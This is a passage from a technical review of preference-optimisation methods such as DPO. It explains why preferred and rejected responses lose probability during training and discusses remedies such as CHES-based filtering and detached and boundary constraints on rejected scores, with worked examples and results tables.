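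Upward pushes spread in the same way as downward ones, but Ren argues that they accumulate differently. Each upward push favours a particular token from the training data, and these tokens differ between examples. Downward pushes also target different tokens, but their side effects all favour whichever token is already most probable, so they reinforce one another. In his account, a preferred response gets a strong upward push from its own pair and a weak downward push from every other pair in the dataset, and the weak pushes eventually add up to more than the strong one.

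One experiment used a very small model that predicts each token from the previous one alone, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. The preferred and rejected sequences were equally long and completely random, so nothing in the data favoured any token. Pushing up the preferred sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Adding equally strong downward pushes on the rejected sequences made the predictions noticeably more peaked, although the leading token sometimes changed during training. This shows that upward and downward pushes can fail to cancel in sequences even when they are equally strong, but not how large the effect is in a language model.

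### What happened to the probabilities in language models

For their main experiments, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They drew 5,000 training examples from Anthropic-HH, a public set of human judgements on assistant dialogues, and did the same with UltraFeedback, a set with AI judgements. For 500 of the training prompts, they recorded how the summed scores of different responses changed, averaged over the prompts. Besides the preferred and rejected responses, they tracked:

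- rewordings of each that kept the meaning or kept the format but changed the meaning
- preferred responses to unrelated questions
- random English sentences
- the words of the preferred response in scrambled order

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised their average summed score from about −130 to −90. The scores of the rewordings and even the rejected responses also rose at first, because these responses resemble the preferred ones, but then fell as the model concentrated probability on the exact wording of the preferred responses.

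Under DPO, the probability of the preferred responses fell, but more slowly than that of their rewordings, which DPO did not directly train the model to produce. The probability of the rejected responses fell faster than that of their own rewordings. The margin between preferred and rejected responses kept growing throughout, so training was going well by the measure that DPO optimises. The probability of scrambled text also fell much faster than it had during fine-tuning, at a similar learning rate. Scrambled text hardly resembles the rejected responses, so similarity to them probably doesn't explain its decline.

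To find out where the probability had gone, Ren looked up the most likely next token at each position in the preferred response, given that response's own text up to that point. The summed score of these top tokens rose by 50 nats, from −113 to −63, within eight epochs (passes through the training data). This was more than the preferred responses had gained from fine-tuning. The top tokens' score also rose when Ren replaced the preceding text with random words, so the predictions were becoming more peaked even in contexts unrelated to the preferred response.

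Each top token is predicted from the preferred response's text rather than from the previous top token, so the string they form may be ungrammatical and isn't something the model would write. Its rising score shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated. This concentration can also lower the preferred response's probability, because the response gains where its next token is already the most likely one but can lose much more at other positions, as the output at 0.15 did in the example. The squeezing effect predicts this pattern, but any other process that sharpened the model's predictions would also raise the string's score.

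Concentrated predictions may also explain repetitive text, since a model with a few dominant tokens and phrases can easily keep repeating them. The thesis prints two repetitive answers from DPO-trained models. One thanks the user over and over for using it, and the other asks dozens of questions beginning "What if it makes you". They resemble the repeated "when" that Rafailov and colleagues got after removing DPO's sigmoid factor. Ren and Sutherland offer concentration as a possible explanation, but did not measure whether repetition increased along with the top tokens' score.

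*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a later paper on models that process images as well as text, also attributes squeezing to the gradient from rejected responses. It links the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small. The paper finds that DPO's sigmoid factor, which should in principle make the gradient from these pairs negligible, often leaves too much of it in place. Some later methods therefore scale down the rejected response's gradient directly.

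### Training on both responses first

If unlikely rejected responses cause the damage, one solution is to make them more likely before pushing them down. Ren and Sutherland tried this by fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then running DPO as usual. DPO still discourages the rejected responses, but in these datasets they are often reasonable ones that happened to lose a comparison, so learning them first also makes other suitable responses more likely.

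The scores changed as they had predicted. During DPO, the scores of the other responses declined more slowly than in the usual procedure, and the top tokens' score dropped sharply at the start instead of rising. They then asked ChatGPT and Claude 3 to compare answers from the model trained on both responses before DPO with answers from a model given ordinary fine-tuning and the same amount of DPO. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the model trained on both responses won.

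| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 47 |
| 2 | 65 | 52 |
| 4 | 69 | 60 |
| 6 | 67 | 54 |

Before DPO, the new procedure gave slightly worse answers, as expected after training on rejected responses. Its later advantage therefore probably did not come simply from seeing more examples during fine-tuning. The size of that advantage is uncertain because results varied widely between judges. After two epochs, the new model's answers won about two-thirds of the comparisons judged by ChatGPT, but close to half of those judged by Claude 3. Ren also reports that both procedures still produced some degenerate answers, though the new one somewhat reduced the problem.

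The method is risky if the rejected responses are harmful, because DPO may not fully undo what the model learned from them. Ren suggests fine-tuning on a varied set of acceptable answers instead, which would make the model's predictions less peaked around the rejected response. He also suggests removing sensitive material from the rejected responses or cutting them into small pieces first.

### Drop, degradation and dispersion

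Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) name three problems with DPO in *3D-Properties*. The first is a *drastic drop* in the rejected response's probability. The second is *degradation into response suppression*, where training then mostly lowers the probability of rejected responses and no longer improves the preferred ones. The third is *dispersion*, where both responses lose probability and responses that appear nowhere in the data gain it.

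For the first two properties, Yan and colleagues rely on the same imbalance between derivatives as Cho and colleagues. The same objection applies, that training adjusts parameters rather than probabilities. Their own appendix shows that the gradients from the two responses are on the same scale for the logits of individual tokens. They maintain that the imbalance still matters over a whole sequence but don't derive how.

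They demonstrate dispersion in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appear in the preference data. At first the preferred responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the preferred responses lost probability too, and the two unseen responses gained it. Each response is a single output, so DPO's side effects cancel within one prompt, and the decline must come from the weights that the prompts share. The unseen responses started as the least likely, at about 0.02 each compared with 0.12 for the others, so their gain doesn't fit the squeezing effect, which favours the most likely output. It fits better with Kim and colleagues' finding that the loss does not control how the model distributes probability outside the dataset.

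The paper's tests on real models give more direct evidence about unlikely rejected responses. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using four combinations of preferred and rejected solutions. The preferred solutions came from either Baichuan2-33B or the dataset's official answers, and the rejected ones from either Baichuan2-33B or a weaker Qwen model. Both Baichuan2 models trained on the same responses, which the researchers justify by saying that the two had been trained similarly. The table shows the percentage of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks on two tests, MATH and SuperCLUE-Math.

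| Preferred from | Rejected from | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Official answers | Baichuan2 | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Official answers | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

When the preferred solutions came from the same source, rejected solutions from Baichuan2 gave better results than those from Qwen in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was large. With official answers as the preferred solutions, the 33B model scored 8 points lower on SuperCLUE-Math with Baichuan2's rejected solutions than with Qwen's. The pattern broadly supports the idea that unlikely rejected responses do more harm, but the two models' solutions also differ in style and in the kinds of mistake they contain,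 so probability may not be the only cause.

The changes in score are harder to reconcile with the three properties. On both models, the preferred solutions' average score per token fell only when both solutions came from Baichuan2, the best combination overall (from −0.918 to −0.968 on the 13B model). The score rose with the other three combinations, even where accuracy dropped below that of the untrained model. A fall in the preferred response's score is therefore not a reliable sign of damage. These runs lasted one epoch, which Yan and colleagues describe as typical for DPO, so they may have ended before the general decline that Ren and Sutherland saw over eight epochs.

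Yan and colleagues attribute the best combination's success to a slower fall in the rejected solutions' score. Of the four combinations, it did have the smallest fall on both models. But the explanation does not hold for the other three, because on the 13B model the least accurate combination had the second-smallest fall.

They also tried weakening the downward push on rejected responses with Flex-DPO, which gives the two responses separate values of $\beta$. With 0.1 for the preferred response and 0.08 for the rejected one, the 33B model's results rose from 29.9 to 30.1 per cent on MATH and from 80.2 to 81.2 on SuperCLUE-Math. These gains are small enough to be noise. When they trained the model to write Chinese poems with strict rules of form, lowering the rejected response's $\beta$ to about 0.08 improved the poems, but lowering it further made them worse. They suspect that if the push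 is too weak, DPO becomes little more than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

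## Why can the preferred response fall along with the rejected one?

In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the preferred responses lost probability even though the loss pushed them up. Razin and colleagues call this *likelihood displacement*. They say it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average summed score of the preferred responses in the training set. They also use the term for a single pair whose preferred response ends training with a lower score than it started with. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), which calls it probability displacement, studies what a DPO-style loss needs to stay stable.

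The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Displacement is *benign* if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, such as the same answer in different words, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse, such as an answer with the opposite meaning. You can't tell which has happened from the preferred response's score.

### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) observed in *Smaug* that preferred responses became less likely under DPO when the two responses in each pair differed by only a few token edits (a small edit distance). In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind RRHF, explain token by token why this happens.

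Suppose two solutions to a mathematics problem are identical except for one number in the middle, which is right in the preferred solution and wrong in the rejected one. Before that number, the two pushes cancel, as in Ren's "I think" example. At the number, the loss raises the probability of the right token and lowers that of the wrong one. After it, the solutions have the same tokens again but their prefixes differ by one number, so the loss raises each token's probability after the preferred prefix and lowers the same token's probability after the rejected one.

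These two pushes are unequal. A push on a token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is stronger for less likely tokens. Pal and colleagues assume that the shared ending is at least as likely after the right number as after the wrong one. Under that assumption, the downward push is stronger, and much of it carries over to the preferred solution because the prefixes are nearly identical.

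For example, suppose the model gives a shared token a probability of 0.9 after the right number and 0.6 after the wrong one, with only one alternative token. The upward push on the shared token's logit is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.4. If both pushes apply fully after either prefix, a small step of size $\eta$ lowers the token's log-probability by about $0.06\eta$ in the preferred solution and $0.24\eta$ in the rejected one. If the right and wrong numbers had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same step raises the right number's log-probability by $0.8\eta$. With fourteen such shared tokens after the number, their combined loss exceeds that gain, so the preferred solution's total score falls.

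Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer's score rose. The score fell when each answer also contained the word "sentiment", and fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement". They also compared the gradients of individual tokens in a similar format. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for matching tokens pointed in similar, sometimes almost parallel, directions.

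### When the two gradients overlap

The same idea applies to any pair. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' summed scores with respect to the model's parameters. After one small DPO step, the scores change by approximately

$$\Delta S(y^+) \approx C\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta S(y^-) \approx C\,\big(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

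where $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-m)$ is positive. The inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ is large when parameter changes that raise one response also raise the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. The preferred response falls if the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$, and the rejected response rises if it exceeds $\|g^-\|^2$. The margin grows in either case, because its change is $C\,\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$.

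Suppose the preferred gradient has length 2, the rejected gradient has length 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The inner product is 4.8, so the preferred score changes by $-0.8C$ and the rejected score by $-4.2C$. If the cosine is 0.5 instead, the inner product is 3 and the preferred score rises by $C$.

Dividing by the lengths shows that the preferred response falls when the cosine exceeds $\|g^+\|/\|g^-\|$. Since a cosine can't exceed one, the rejected gradient must be longer than the preferred one, as well as similar in direction. In Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' experiments, it often was longer. This may be because unlikely tokens produce longer gradients, so responses that are less likely under the model tend to have longer gradients too. If the preferred gradient is the longer one, both responses can rise, which is a problem when the rejected response is unsafe.

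When Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on a summarisation dataset, both responses' summed scores tended to fall, with the rejected one falling further. But in the GPT-2 tests, the inner product was small enough that, under the condition, the preferred answers with added endings should have become more likely, and they became less likely. The researchers suggest that the small-step approximation may be too loose. The formula also covers only the update from a response's own pair, whereas every pair in the GPT-2 datasets changed the probability of the same ending. The formula explains how a preferred response can fall, but it is less reliable for predicting when one will.

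*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a similar result for pairs whose responses are similar. In its experiment, the preferred response's score rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected response's score fell throughout. Kim and colleagues suggest that displacement may also occur because updates spread between responses with similar meanings, which they call semantic spillover.

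### Displacement with one-token answers

Shared endings can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues also found drops in the preferred response's probability when each response was a single token. They used 1,000 prompts, each of which gave a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked whether the model would say it. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on one-word answers, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt. They repeated this up to ten times with different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss increased at any step. The table shows the preferred token's largest drop in probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

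| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest drop in preferred token's probability | Worse answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

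The largest drop in the preferred token's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, was benign. Nearly all of the probability went to other forms of the same word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space before it, which are separate tokens. Answers with a different meaning gained probability only when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

Those harmful shifts were also brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen in all eight stable runs by step 5, by 0.40 on average. By step 25, lower-case "no" had gained 0.90, which left little probability for "Yes". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", each of the worse answers was among the biggest gainers in only one of five runs, and "Sure" finished 0.86 above its starting probability. In four of the six settings, the preferred token was more likely at the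 end of training than at the start, so comparing only those two points would not show displacement.

The experiment still shows that some suggested causes are not necessary for the drop. Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, multiple training examples, multi-token responses or the fine-tuning stage before DPO. Here, large drops occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers, and they also occurred without the initial fine-tuning.

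### Why moving away from "Never" can favour "Yes"

Razin and colleagues attribute these shifts to how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden state. The logits of tokens with similar output vectors therefore tend to rise and fall together when the hidden state changes.

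Suppose the hidden state and the output vectors have only two dimensions, and the vocabulary contains only "No", "Never" and "Yes". The hidden state starts at (0, 0), so the three tokens are equally likely. DPO prefers "No" to "Never", and the direction that widens their margin fastest is the difference between their output vectors, (0.5, −0.3). Moving the hidden state by that amount has this result:

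| Token | Output vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 0) | −0.50 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 0.3) | −0.84 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.50 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 0.34, so the loss falls. But "Never" lies in roughly the same direction as "No", only further out, so moving away from "Never" also means moving away from "No" and towards "Yes".

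In general, if $W^+$ and $W^-$ are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, this movement changes the preferred token's logit in proportion to $\|W^+\|^2 - \langle W^+, W^-\rangle$, which is $1 - 1.5$ in the example. This expression has the same form as the one for gradient entanglement, with output vectors in place of gradients. Tokens whose output vectors align best with $W^+ - W^-$ gain the most. In the models tested, most of that difference was perpendicular to $W^+$, so the gains could easily go to tokens with little connection to the preferred one.

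The example keeps the output vectors fixed, but training also changes them. Changing them raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the squared length of the hidden state. This effect is zero at the start of the example because the hidden state is zero, but in a real model it counteracts displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state is fixed and only the output vectors change, training on a single pair of one-token responses can never make the preferred token less likely. The squeezing effect alone therefore can't explain the drops with one-token answers.

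### A similarity score for longer responses

A longer response has a hidden state before each of its tokens. To extend the analysis, Razin and colleagues treat every hidden state as a separate quantity that training can adjust freely. Besides the effect of the output vectors, the change in the preferred response's score then depends on inner products between hidden states. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, determined by the model's predictions at the two positions. On average more than 69 per cent of the coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets, so they set them all to one. This gives the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

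$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the hidden states before each token of the preferred response, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is the dot product of $H^+$ and $H^-$ minus the squared length of $H^+$. It is positive when $H^-$ extends further in the direction of $H^+$ than $H^+$ itself does. For example, if $H^+$ is (3, 0) and $H^-$ is (5, 2), the score is $15 - 9 = 6$, and the theory predicts that the preferred response's probability is at risk of falling. If $H^-$ is (2, 4) instead, the score is $6 - 9 = -3$. Computing the score requires one pass of the data through the model and no gradients.

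To test this, they computed CHES scores for the pairs in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human judgements. From each dataset they took five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's scores were, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell. In the groups with the lowest scores, that probability rose. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

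Two simple measures of similarity, edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states, did not predict the falls. When Razin and colleagues grouped pairs by edit distance instead, the preferred responses rose in almost every group and fell only slightly in the others. Pal and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for near-identical pairs in controlled settings but not for ordinary preference data.

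CHES's success may come partly from response length. Hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products, in over 99 per cent of cases for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Pairs with longer rejected responses therefore tend to score higher, and in the high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. Neither of the two measures compared with CHES was a simple difference in length, so the comparison doesn't show how much the hidden states add beyond length. For filtering data, Razin and colleagues use a version that divides each sum by the number of tokens.

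### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The most serious case came from safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more often. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and set aside 15 per cent for testing. The model being trained generated two responses to each prompt. Another model classified each response as a refusal or not, and refusal was preferred to compliance. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred response.

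After one epoch of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Nothing in the training data rewarded helpful answers, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. The rejected responses were on-policy, so sampling from the model being trained does not by itself prevent this kind of damage.

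In over 70 per cent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" and "Never", and they tended to have high length-normalised CHES scores, as did pairs in which both responses complied. Refusal rates fell after training on either type of pair alone. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave results similar to the original run, so the reward model's choices probably did not cause the fall.

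In another control, each pair contained a refusal and a compliant answer from other models, both labelled by people. The preferred responses became more likely and refusal rates did not drop. This supports the explanation that pairs of similar responses cause the damage, but the control also used a learning rate one fifth as high. For each dataset, Razin and colleagues had chosen the highest rate they tried that still reduced the loss over training. The original run's rate was therefore fairly high, and a lower one might have done less harm.

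They then compared two remedies. One was to add an *NLL term*, a supervised loss equal to the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response. With weight $\lambda$, this term adds $\lambda\|g^+\|^2$ to the rate at which the preferred response's score rises. They tried three weights for each model and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The other was to train with ordinary DPO on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Both prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more than the NLL term.

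The filtered dataset contained only about 18 of roughly 370 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32. One epoch on this subset has far fewer updates than one epoch on the full dataset, which would limit the damage whichever pairs were kept. The comparison did not include a random 5 per cent of the data, which would have separated the effect of choosing dissimilar pairs from the effect of training less. Training less could explain why refusal rates did not fall, but not why they rose. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more made refusal rates fall again.

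### How far the explanation extends

Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has often improved models' ability to follow instructions. They expect displacement to be harmful in mathematics, where few responses are correct and almost any probability the preferred response loses would go to a wrong one. Yan and colleagues' results on mathematics don't fit this well, since the preferred solutions' average score per token fell only with the best combination of training data. A correct solution can lose probability to other correct solutions with different wording, so even in mathematics a falling score may be harmless.

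Their theory also leaves out much of the network. It treats hidden states after different prefixes as independent, although a real model computes them with shared weights. It covers only the direction of change at a single moment in training. It also can't generally identify which longer responses will gain probability, so a high CHES score indicates that the preferred response may become less likely, but not whether the result will be benign or catastrophic.

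The score also covers only one pair at a time, although other pairs can add to the fall. Razin and colleagues derive this effect for one-token answers. Suppose the preferred answer is "No" for one prompt, while for another prompt "Yes" is preferred to "Maybe". If the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "Maybe" on the first prompt too, training on the second prompt will usually make "No" less likely on the first. The push towards "Yes" carries over because the two prompts have similar hidden states, even though the preferences do not contradict each other. This may be why other researchers saw displacement get worse as they added training examples.

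Removing similar pairs may also discard useful data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) accepts that similar pairs may cause displacement, but argues that they can still provide useful local information, even if a margin-based loss extracts it poorly. For example, two nearly identical solutions, one right and one wrong, show exactly where the mistake is. Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES score would help with general instruction-following, where such comparisons may be worth keeping.

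## How do the detached and boundary constraints hold negative scores in range?

Wang and colleagues had earlier protected the model without filtering out any pairs, by limiting the loss's effect on rejected responses. Their *constraint alignment loss* adds one of two constraints to the plain contrastive loss. The *detached constraint* removes the direct downward push on rejected responses. The *boundary constraint* reverses that push once a rejected response scores a set distance below the worst preferred one. Both use per-token average scores, $s^+$ for a preferred response and $s^-$ for a rejected one.

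### What a wrong solution contains

Wang and colleagues argue that wrong solutions deserve some protection because a capable fine-tuned model wrote them. In one of their examples, Kate has three boxes of 64 crayons, melts 8 crayons into each "crayon muffin" and sells the muffins for $1.50 each. A fine-tuned model correctly calculates that she has 192 crayons, but then adds 8 instead of dividing by 8, and multiplies the resulting 200 muffins by $1.50 to get $300 instead of $36. The grammar, the first calculation and the last multiplication are all fine, but lowering the solution's score can make all of them less likely.

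Measurements on newer models suggest that this is typical. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, assessed each step of 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B and found that 49.9 per cent of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were correct. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, found that 88 per cent of 3,000 wrong solutions had at least one correct step before the first error, and these correct openings made up 34 per cent of the steps on average. The Llama models of 2023 were weaker, so their wrong solutions may have contained fewer correct steps.

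The correct openings of failed solutions can also be useful. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 continuations of each opening on 30 competition problems. On 8 problems, the model had failed all 32 original attempts but reached the right answer from at least one opening. Some of that success may come from the extra attempts, since 32 failed solutions allow up to 1,024 continuations per problem.

Two other findings suggest the same thing. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a base model on 50 solutions with wrong answers brought out its reasoning about as well as fine-tuning on 50 correct ones. With so few examples, the model probably learned how to lay out solutions more than it learned mathematics, but a loss that suppresses wrong solutions could suppress that layout too. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of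 Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers and rewards the correct ones. When a training step did least to make the correct answers more likely, the answers marked wrong tended to be nearly correct, or correct but in the wrong format.

### The training procedure

Wang and colleagues start with a model fine-tuned on worked reference solutions. They sample six solutions to each question from it at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and sort the solutions by final answer. They then train the model further on the sum of the supervised loss for the reference solution and the ranking loss for the samples.

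If four samples are right and two are wrong, the ranking loss compares eight pairs. If all six are right or all six are wrong, there are no pairs and only the supervised loss remains.

Sorting solutions by final answer takes little effort but is imprecise. Xie and colleagues found that 18.2 per cent of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and judged the solutions with correct answers noticeably better overall.

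With $P$ and $N$ again standing for the preferred and rejected samples, the gradient of the unconstrained ranking loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{A}\sum_{P}\sum_{N} e^{s^- - s^+}\big(\nabla_\theta s^+ - \nabla_\theta s^-\big), \qquad A = 1 + \sum_{P}\sum_{N} e^{s^- - s^+}$$

As in DPO, the upward and downward pushes in each pair have the same weight. The two constraints change only what happens to the rejected score.

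### The detached constraint

Machine-learning software can *detach* a number, which means using its value in a calculation but treating it as a constant when computing the gradient. The detached constraint applies this operation, $D$, to every rejected score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}} = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{P}\sum_{N} e^{D(s^-) - s^+}\Big], \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}} = -\frac{1}{A}\sum_{P}\sum_{N} e^{s^- - s^+}\,\nabla_\theta s^+$$

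The loss has the same value as before, but its gradient no longer includes the term that lowered the rejected score. The rejected score now only affects how hard the loss pushes the preferred score up. For a pair with a preferred score of −0.40, the weight of that push is 0.55 if the rejected score is −0.20, 0.48 if it is −0.50 and 0.38 if it is −0.90. A correct solution therefore gets a stronger push when the wrong one has a higher score.

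With several solutions, the double sum factors into $\sum_N e^{s^-}$ times $\sum_P e^{-s^+}$. The wrong solutions therefore affect the total push that a question receives, but how it is divided among the correct solutions depends only on their own scores. A correct solution at −0.60 gets 22 per cent more than one at −0.40. This is close to ordinary supervised training on the model's own correct solutions, with weights that vary between questions and between solutions.

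Detaching a score does not freeze it. The formula that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived for gradient entanglement also covers losses that push the two responses with different weights. Setting the rejected response's weight to zero gives

$$\Delta s^+ \approx \eta w\,\|g^+\|^2, \qquad \Delta s^- \approx \eta w\,\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $w$ is the weight of the upward push, and $g^+$ and $g^-$ are now the gradients of the average scores. The inner product grows with the number of tokens the responses share, so raising a correct solution often raises a similar wrong one.

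The rejected score can even rise more than the preferred score. If the gradients have lengths 2 and 3 and the cosine between them is 0.8, the preferred score rises by $4\eta w$ and the rejected score by $4.8\eta w$, so the margin shrinks. The margin grows only if $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ is smaller than $\|g^+\|^2$. The ordinary pairwise loss raises the preferred score under the same condition. When a pair fails this condition, a small step with the ordinary loss widens the margin but makes the preferred response less likely, while a small step with the detached loss makes the preferred response more likely but narrows the margin.

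*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports this kind of spillover in OPT-350M, a small language model, fine-tuned on preferred responses alone. The rejected responses became more likely along with the preferred ones and sometimes scored higher than them. In Ren and Sutherland's fine-tuning runs, the rejected responses also became more likely at first, but later became less likely. A rejected score can therefore rise or fall under the detached constraint.

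### The boundary constraint

Wang and colleagues also wanted to know whether lowering the rejected scores slightly would work better than not lowering them at all. Their boundary constraint adds a second exponential to each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{P}\sum_{N}\big(e^{s^- - s^+} + e^{T - s^-}\big)\Big]$$

The first exponential shrinks as the rejected score falls, and the second grows. The number $T$ determines where they balance. If $T$ is constant, a gradient step moves the rejected score in proportion to

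$$e^{T - s^-} - e^{s^- - s^+}$$

A positive coefficient raises the score and a negative one lowers it. The coefficient is zero when the two exponents are equal, which happens at $s^- = (T + s^+)/2$. To place this point at a chosen boundary $B$, we set $T = 2B - s^+$. Wang and colleagues put the boundary a distance $b$ below the lowest-scoring correct solution:

$$B = s^+_{\min} - b, \qquad T = 2s^+_{\min} - 2b - s^+$$

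$T$ varies between pairs to keep the boundary the same for all of them. Substituting $T$ into the coefficient gives $e^{-s^+}\big(e^{2B - s^-} - e^{s^-}\big)$, where the bracket no longer depends on the preferred score. All the pairs that include a given wrong solution therefore switch from lowering its score to raising it at the same point, $s^- = B$.

Suppose there is one correct solution, with a score of −0.40, and $b$ is 0.15. The boundary is then −0.55 and $T$ is −0.70.

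| Rejected score | $e^{T - s^-}$ | $e^{s^- - s^+}$ | Coefficient on rejected score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.741 | 1.000 | −0.259 | lowered |
| −0.50 | 0.819 | 0.905 | −0.086 | lowered |
| −0.55 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0 | none |
| −0.70 | 1.000 | 0.741 | +0.259 | raised |
| −1.00 | 1.350 | 0.549 | +0.801 | raised |

The coefficient pushes the score back towards the boundary at −0.55. It grows with distance from the boundary and has the same size at −0.40 and −0.70, which are equally far from it. The strength of the push is the coefficient divided by the expression inside the logarithm, which is about 2.7 near the boundary.

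Since perplexity is $e^{-s}$, a $b$ of 0.15 means that a wrong solution at the boundary has a perplexity about 16 per cent higher than that of the worst correct solution, or 1.73 compared with 1.49 in the example. This small difference compounds with each token. If both solutions have 100 tokens, the wrong one is about 3.3 million times less likely than the worst correct one.

Wang and colleagues used validation data to choose $b$ from values between 0 and 0.5. They tested four models on four datasets, and 0.15 was the best value in 12 of the 16 combinations. In the other four, the best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.40. At $b = 0$, the loss pulls each wrong solution's score towards that of the worst correct one. As $b$ becomes very large, the added term vanishes, leaving only the plain contrastive loss.

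The boundary may also help limit the squeezing effect, because the constraint starts pushing the other way before a sampled solution becomes very unlikely.

A drawback is that the loss raises any rejected response below the boundary, even one that started there. A wrong solution more than about 0.35 below the boundary gets a stronger upward push than the correct solution it is paired with. At −1.00 in the example, the coefficients are 0.801 for the wrong solution and 0.549 for the correct one. The upward push is reasonable for a nearly correct solution in unusual wording, but some very unlikely samples may be garbled, and the loss would then train the model to write garbled text.

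### The threshold is not really constant

The derivation treats $T$ as a constant, but $T$ contains the preferred scores, which change during training. With one correct solution, $T = s^+ - 2b$. If the gradient also passes through $T$, the coefficient on the preferred score becomes

$$e^{s^- - s^+} - e^{T - s^-}$$

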